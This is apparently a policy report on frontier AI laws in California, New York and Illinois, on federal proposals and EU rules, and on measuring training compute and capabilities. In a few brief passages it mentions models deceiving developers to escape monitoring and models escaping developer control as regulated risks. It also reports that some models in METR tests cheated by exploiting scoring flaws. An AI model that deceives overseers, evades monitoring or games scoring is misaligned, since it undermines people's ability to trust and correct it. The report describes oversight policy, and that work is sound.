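In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies did call one duty "infeasible", the duty to report incidents involving models that other companies had modified and now controlled. This was the strongest technical objection in the letters, because a developer that has released its weights for anyone to download can't monitor every copy. An exemption for models that others had substantially modified would have solved the problem. The September amendments did not include one, and the groups were still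 asking for it that month. Opponents won changes instead to several duties that developers could have met.

The committee's list has no separate entry for some of the reporting duties that were dropped, and refers only to "simplifying disclosure requirements". The July text would have required developers to state whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model under their control, and how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. Developers would also have had to explain why they released each model, and disclose how much access outside testers had and what restrictions the company placed on their findings. The final act requires developers to report only the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company knows what it let its testers do and whether it has a way to shut a model down, so neither cost nor difficulty of measurement explains why these duties were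 dropped.

The list also omits the duty to report a first threshold crossing. The act partly replaces this duty with transparency reports and the summaries sent to Cal OES, but the state may learn of a crossing up to three months after it happens, instead of within 15 days.

Confidentiality is a more convincing reason for the changes to published documents. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition compared publishing a detailed account of a developer's cybersecurity to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. The California Report had also recommended care with specific vulnerabilities, though it supported publishing general information about risk. For assessments of internal use, the compromise gave the state a default schedule of every three months in return, whereas the July text had let each developer choose its own. The trade groups also opposed the new version, calling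 quarterly reports "unnecessary" and warning that hackers might steal them from the state.

SB 53 gives the state less access to safety protocols than SB 1047 would have, and confidentiality doesn't explain the difference. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted protocols. SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions and keep the full text for five years, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, it gives officials no authority to review the redacted material.

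Raising the revenue threshold spared medium-sized companies the cost of writing and maintaining a safety framework. The trade groups' main complaint, however, was that the law already ignored small developers of powerful models, and they wanted it to depend on a model's risk. The amendment also extended some duties to smaller developers, a side effect its critics seldom mention. The July text imposed no duties on developers below the revenue threshold, but under the act, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, whatever its revenue.

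The final act also lowered the overall maximum penalty but raised the maximum for minor violations. In July, the bill had three levels of penalty. An accidental violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, carried a fine of at most $10,000, which a first offender could avoid by correcting the violation within 30 days. The $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger for a second time. Under the final act, fines depend on severity, up to a single maximum of $1 million, and developers have no right to correct a mistake first. The new maximum is a tenth of the old one, but a hundred times the earlier limit for a late report. The trade groups then complained that $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error.

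### Whom the September amendments were meant to satisfy

Wiener most likely made the cuts to secure Governor Newsom's signature, since Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and his office took part in the discussions. Wiener did not clearly need the trade groups' help in the Legislature, where the committee had approved the bill 10–0 in July and the Assembly passed the final version 57–7. TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked him for the improvements but continued to oppose the bill unless he amended it further.

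Anthropic was the only AI company that publicly supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates", and said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. It also argued that without a law, companies might cut back their disclosures to compete. If Anthropic was right about existing practice, most of the final duties were feasible. But the letter concerned the narrowed bill, so it gives little evidence about whether the removed duties were feasible.

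OpenAI tried to limit the duties in a different way. In August, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The policy researcher Miles Brundage called the argument disingenuous, according to Transformer, because OpenAI had never set out principles for federal regulation. The final act makes a much narrower concession, letting Cal OES accept compliance with a federal standard only if that standard is at least as strict as California's.

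The sponsors, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, supported the bill throughout. Woodside defended it as "evidence-generating policy", but the amendments had removed some of the best sources of that evidence, including audits and the reporting of stolen weights.

### New York keeps its deadline and loses its audits

New York's RAISE Act was stronger than SB 53 in some respects when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It counted as safety incidents events that had not yet hurt anyone but gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, praised it for covering stolen model weights, which she called a "huge red flag". The bill also let state officials see most of what companies redacted.

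Governor Hochul had a strong bargaining position because the bill would have died unless she acted by the end of the year. She signed it on 19 December, on condition that lawmakers amend it in 2026. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, reports that the changes followed industry pressure against sponsors who wanted stronger safeguards. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, the act she signed still required the audits. Lawmakers removed that requirement in amendments she signed on 27 March 2026, before it took effect.

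| | Passed June 2025, signed December | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers spending over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly, with a redacted report published | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
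| Report on each new model | None | Required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Normally every three months |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act requires more kinds of report than the original because it copied California's transparency reports and summaries of internal use. But it lost the strongest means of checking the reports. It also lost a rule against deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though that rule limited conduct and was not a reporting duty.

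Hochul's stated reason was that the law created "a unified benchmark" with California. That explains why New York adopted California's definitions and dropped the audits, which California did not require. It doesn't explain why lawmakers removed whistleblower protections that California's law has, added ownership statements that it lacks, and kept a deadline much shorter than California's. The choice of what to align looks more like the result of a negotiation than of a principle.

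*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports this reading, reporting that the audits were dropped "after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence". The pressure extended to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI rules, said it would target Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the act's authors, in his campaign for Congress. Transformer lists OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman among the fund's backers, but OpenAI itself welcomed the agreed version of the law in December, as did Anthropic.

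The 72-hour deadline survived, which suggests that companies could tolerate it, at least with narrower definitions. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline just by putting off a formal decision. But fewer kinds of events now appear to trigger the deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the three state laws as generally requiring actual harm, so New York seems to have given up the broader definition that Tsalidis praised.

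New York also kept a way to restore some of what it had removed. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office can use this power without waiting for the legislature, but only within the limits of the act. California gave its agency no such power.

### Illinois brings back the audit

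Illinois's law follows the same model as California's and New York's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. Its main addition is the yearly audit that the other two states had dropped. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also notes that a developer can comply by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

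NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that the audits were premature because there were no certified auditors and no established methods or safety standards. California's analysts had considered nearly the same objection in 2025 and answered it with a delay until 2030. Illinois allowed less time and still kept its audit requirement, which is good evidence that the shortage of auditors did not force California or New York to drop theirs.

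The audits may not work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, calls them relatively modest because an auditor will check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate. This avoids the need for agreed safety standards, but an auditor can hardly check a promise that a company "may also solicit external expert input". Under California's deleted version, auditors would have reported any passages too vague to check.

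By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the Illinois bill with the audits in it, even though they would have to pay for them. This was stronger evidence about what they could accept than their support for the RAISE Act in December 2025, which followed an agreement to weaken that bill. Trade associations still called the audits unworkable. Legislators who hear that "the industry" can't meet a duty therefore have reason to ask which companies are saying so.

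### The federal proposals

Congress had no frontier AI law to amend, so its drafters could choose among the states' duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, it would require the frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports familiar from state laws. It would go further than Illinois on audits. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation within a year of enactment and again every six months. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate for catastrophic risks and whether it had complied with the law. The verifier would have access to unredacted material, and the federal government could order extra audits after an incident.

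The draft would also bring back reports of incidents that have not caused harm, which should make a theft of model weights reportable before anyone is injured. But it leaves out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, the main kind of incident that the state laws cover without an injury. Developers would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing. They would have 15 days, as in California, rather than the 72 hours New York allows.

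The draft's three-year suspension of state laws would make these differences matter more. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the suspension to affect the California, New York and Illinois acts most. New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadline and their ownership statements but gain more frequent and more demanding audits. Illinois's condition that a federal standard include rigorous audits would have no effect if Congress suspended the Illinois act. Still, the draft is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

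OpenAI made its own proposal on 2 June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls it "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would copy the three state laws into federal law and then override the states. One of the three, the Illinois act, requires audits, so the proposal would presumably make them a national duty. It would also give companies the single set of rules that OpenAI sought in 2025, but with more duties than OpenAI was willing to accept at the time.

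By August, advocacy groups were asking for much more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that government officials examine developers themselves, supported by accredited private verifiers. Developers could choose their verifiers at first, but the government would eventually assign one for each area of risk. Assigning verifiers would address a weakness of most audit proposals, which is that an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their research and development, a subject SB 53 does not cover.

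### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft, under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided that payment did not depend on the results. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of certain kinds of catastrophe, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

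The 72-hour deadline in Anthropic's draft works differently from New York's. In New York, the developer must report soon after it has reason to believe that an incident has happened. Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator would report a danger it had found by testing, within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. A danger found in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore go unreported for weeks. But the evaluator would have less reason than the developer to conceal the danger, and could report it before any incident.

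Most of the criticism concerned what the government could do with such a report. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this limit could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model's release. He also considers the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's proposed FRONTIER Act, and fears that passing the draft would prevent stronger laws later.

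Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He said some of the company's newer ideas, such as slowing AI development, were not yet ready to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company need not circulate its ideal bill. But he objects that a draft becomes the starting point for negotiation, so circulating a weak one signals that the company would accept a weak law.

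The history of the state bills supports Mowshowitz on this point. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost duties between their strongest versions and their final texts, so a federal bill that starts with few duties may well end with fewer. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic as being on the defensive, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the draft. Anthropic agreed to do so because safety advocates found its proposal too weak, whereas amendments in 2025 had mostly responded to companies that found a bill too strong.

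### Wider proposals at the end of 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December, so the states' duties remained in place. California's legislators then proposed requirements that were in neither of Wiener's bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. AB 1 would place evaluators inside companies, and SB 27 would add reports on compute and automated research.

AI incidents during 2026 helped supporters argue for wider duties. Newsweek's coverage of the new California bills, for example, quoted a lawyer on the Hugging Face incident. The incidents' effect on legislators' views is harder to judge, because companies' positions were shifting too. Illinois had already passed its audit requirement with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Great American AI Act had proposed a stricter version in June.

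## Can training compute be measured well enough to decide who is covered?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU all use training compute to decide which models they cover. Developers can estimate it fairly accurately, often before training starts, and the remaining error matters only to the few developers whose models are close to a threshold. The harder problem is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, so training compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of how dangerous a model is, even when it is measured correctly.

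### Two ways to estimate compute

One method works from the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is therefore roughly:

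C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53. But developers usually train a model further after this first and largest stage, known as pre-training. If the later training adds 10%, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP and the law covers the model.

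The developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens, so it knows both. The developer has to count a token each time the model trains on it. In one example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer trains a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 18 times too high.

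The other method works from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N), the training time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed in operations per second (H), and the utilisation (U), which is the share of that peak speed the chips achieve in practice:

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, but at 35% it is 9.1 × 10^25, which is below. The total crosses the threshold at 38.6%, so a developer that can only guess its utilisation in advance can't be sure whether the law will apply.

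Utilisation varies because chips break down or wait for data from one another. Peak speed also varies because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer has to use the peak speed for the precision it trained with.

The design formula is usually easier to use for pre-training, but it fits reinforcement learning less well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token instead of six. Records of chip use may be simpler to use for reinforcement learning.

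A developer can also use one method to check the other. The 400-billion-parameter model would need 37% utilisation to finish pre-training in 60 days on those 50,000 chips, which is plausible. If the figure had been 150%, the developer would know it had made a mistake.

### Which operations count

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and usually more specialised set of examples. The act's definition doesn't mention synthetic data (training material generated by an AI model) or distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

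The Commission's guidelines deal with both. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Type of computing | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including examples the developer discards |
| Earlier training of existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
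| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score the main model's answers | No |
| Safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

These rules can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Now suppose the developer used the 400-billion-parameter model to generate ten trillion tokens and kept the best one trillion as part of those 15 trillion. Generating the ten trillion took about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. All of that counts, so the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the 70-billion-parameter model is above the threshold.

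When a small model is distilled from a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the small model's total, although the small model may owe much of its ability to it. This is a serious gap, but counting that compute would put almost any model distilled from a frontier model above the threshold, including many too weak to be dangerous.

### Errors, deadlines and modified models

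In the EU, a developer may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of its estimate, if it documents its assumptions. A developer that honestly estimated 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used nearly 1.3 × 10^25 without notifying anyone. SB 53 prescribes no method or margin of error, so a developer that estimates 9.6 × 10^25 has to judge for itself how much risk to take.

An error of 30% is small compared with how fast training runs have grown. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) cites a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much training compute as models in 2023. That is growth of about 4.6 times a year, so 30% equals only two months of growth. If a developer wrongly places one model just below the threshold, its next model will probably be clearly above it.

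Outsiders' estimates of training compute are less certain. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU normally treats a model as general-purpose, and another 126 that might have been above it.

The EU's two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training does. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it doesn't, the developer must keep monitoring compute for as long as it develops the model, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and explains the method. For the 400-billion-parameter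 model, the developer would report 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, including the later training it planned.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

SB 53 has no such notification, but it also applies early because it covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train it.

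Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the EU classes the original as posing systemic risk and the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

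The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1% of pre-training compute. A company could therefore use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards without coming near the limit. SB 53 also seems to leave out such companies, because it covers only those that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

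### Compute as a guide to capability

The main weakness of compute as a trigger is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Even the lowest estimate is a problem for a fixed threshold. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after about two years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, the same drop will take about seven months. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models. A threshold at any level would be of little use if developers could train catastrophically dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, which *The Closing Window* warns might eventually happen.

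Developers can also improve results by using more compute at inference, which is when a trained model answers a question. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a system that uses more compute at inference. None of the thresholds it reviews counts inference compute.

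*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining training and inference compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms. This might track capability better than training compute alone, but it would be hard to use as a legal threshold. One user may run a model for a second and another for a week, so the model has no single amount of inference compute. A regulator could set a standard amount, but the choice would be somewhat arbitrary, and testing what the model can do with that much compute would be more informative.

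A developer might also deliberately stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* describes four techniques for doing so, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference. The EU's counting rules don't address inference, but they help with reuse and expansion because a developer that builds on existing weights has to include the compute that went into them.

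Bommasani and colleagues concluded in the California Report that lawmakers should not use training compute alone to decide who is covered. They thought it might work best as an easy first check to find models that may need closer attention.

The EU has partly adopted this approach. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can use test results or forecasts to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides, and it can't rely on its safeguards to make the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for these designations in its plans for 2026. SB 53 has no procedure for exempting a weak model above the threshold or adding a dangerous one below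 it.

### The choice between 10^25 and 10^26

AB 1 would lower California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. In the EU, where the threshold is already 10^25, France and Germany have pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the EU's threshold "outdated" in comments quoted by Euronews (2025). The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

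There is a case for raising the EU's compute threshold and for lowering California's, because the two laws have different targets. The EU's strictest duties are for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. As more models that lag behind the leaders pass 10^25 FLOP, a higher threshold would fit the definition better. California's SB 53 targets a fixed amount of harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident. The Assembly committee's analysts noted that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of such harm may need less compute.

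The choice of threshold also affects how large a company must be before the law covers it. With the chips in the earlier example and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, those would cost about $14 million, compared with about $140 million for 10^26 FLOP. Many more companies can afford the smaller sum, so a threshold of 10^25 is easier to justify for a short notification than for an expensive set of duties.

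Governments will need to revise any initial threshold, which is easier in the EU than in California. The Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among that year's priorities, though in April the Commission had not committed to a change. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, which the Legislature must then pass as a bill. If that took a year, the recommended threshold would be out of date by a factor of three, even on the lowest estimate of efficiency gains.

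### Revenue, spending, users and tests

Lawmakers could use other triggers, either in place of compute or alongside it.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Cheap to estimate | Misses efficient training and heavy inference |
| Annual revenue | After the year ends | Already in the company's accounts | Misses well-funded developers with few sales |
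| Spending on AI development | As the money is spent | Covers developers before they have a product | Needs a rule on which spending counts |
| Number of users | After release | Shows how many people depend on the model | Misses internal use |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Closest to the danger itself | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |

The number of users is a poor trigger for duties aimed at catastrophic risk. A company's most capable model may be one that only its own staff use, and developers of models that anyone can download may not know how many people use them. The EU can still take user numbers into account when it designates a model, for example if at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use it. Capability tests address the risk more directly, but they come too late for duties that apply during training.

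The revenue threshold has caused the most argument. Trade associations that objected to SB 53's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue pointed to DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful model.

They also quoted the California Report, which cautions against ordinary measures of company size for this reason. Bommasani and colleagues add that such measures can cover very large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Anthropic defended the exemption, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

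DeepSeek is a weak example for the trade associations' case. By the calculation above, training its V3 model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold and a third of the EU's, so SB 53 would not have covered V3 even without the revenue threshold. The example is better evidence against relying on compute.

Revenue alone doesn't bring a company under SB 53, so the act also avoids the opposite error that Bommasani and colleagues describe. A bank with billions in revenue has no duties under it unless the bank trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

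Anthropic's defence is only partly convincing for the same reason. The revenue threshold matters only for developers that have passed 10^26 operations or intend to, which probably means spending more than $100 million on computing. A company that can afford this is not an ordinary small business. It may have almost no revenue if investors are paying for its research, but it could afford to write a safety framework. Even below the revenue threshold, it would have SB 53's basic duties, which the trade associations' letter overlooked.

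Spending is a better measure of what such a company can afford. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would apply basic duties to every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Its middle tier of duties pairs a revenue threshold of only $50 million with a threshold of $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

A spending threshold needs careful drafting, because a company that buys its chips may spread the cost over several years in its accounts, while one that rents them records the cost at once. The bill therefore counts development spending regardless of how the company accounts for it. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much of a shared data centre or a researcher's salary counts as AI development.

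## Can developers measure dangerous capabilities and risk well enough to report them?

Developers can measure many of the capabilities that worry legislators, but much less precisely than they can measure training compute. The risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe is harder to measure, because developers have to combine test results with judgements about who might misuse the model, how well its safeguards work and how the model itself behaves. A law can reasonably require developers to publish test results now, along with their methods and margins of error, but if it required a probability of catastrophe, the figure would mostly reflect guesses.

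### What California and the EU ask for

SB 53 lets each large developer choose the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. Under the text in AGORA's archive, the developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses those thresholds. The developer's transparency report for a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps taken under the framework. The developer can put this information in a system card, the document about a model's abilities and tests that leading companies usually publish at release.

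The act doesn't require a developer to explain how it ran a test or how uncertain the result is. But its definition of catastrophic risk affects which tests are useful, because the definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form without a foundation model. If a model can recite the steps for growing a pathogen, the developer still has to find out how much that adds to what people could learn from a search engine or a textbook.

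Developers can also change the thresholds they choose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Allowing changes is sensible while tests are improving, but anyone comparing two reports from one company has to check whether the threshold stayed the same.

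The rules for internal use are looser. A large developer usually sends summaries to Cal OES every three months, but it can specify another reasonable schedule in writing. The act doesn't list what a summary must contain, so summaries could range from two paragraphs to forty pages.

The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding about method. Kodama and Chen explain that evaluators should have adequate staff, computing power and access to the model. That access may include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards, which is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Developers that sign it must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

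The Code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can express the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", so a company can comply without stating a percentage. Much of the Code depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which the European AI Office will have to interpret case by case.

### How to measure a time horizon

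One of the best-known capability measures comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four hours. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can work alone, because the model may finish much faster than the human.

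METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people need two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours. Each model attempts every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores.

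METR then fits a curve to the results. Longer tasks are usually harder for models, so the success rate falls as the human time, t, increases. In simplified form, the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With a 50% horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

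A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about which tasks the model always completes than about its average success rate.

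The process takes METR at least one to two weeks per model. A developer could do something similar before release and have the result in time for its transparency report.

### Why the measure is getting harder to take

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried them.

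This success makes the next measurement harder, because a model that completes nearly every task leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR had already warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. For training compute, the EU allows an error of 30% in either direction, so the top of the range is less than twice the bottom.

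Longer tasks would help, but METR has to find out how long they take people. Three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 27 hours would require 2,430 hours of skilled work, more than a full-time employee does in a year, and any failed attempts would add to that. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

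*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in these human times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend across models is therefore more reliable than any one model's score, which is a difficulty for reporting laws that mostly require information about one model at a time.

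The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

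Programs cannot score much of the work that models still do badly. In one test described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, but measuring this takes human judges, who are slower than an automatic check and may disagree with one another.

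### From a capability to a risk

A time horizon is not a measure of danger. A long horizon on cybersecurity tasks suggests that a model could carry out a more difficult attack, but a regulator can learn little from it about the model's knowledge of biology. For biological weapons, developers can test models on questions written by experts. Researchers can also run randomised trials that compare people working with an AI model to people working without one.

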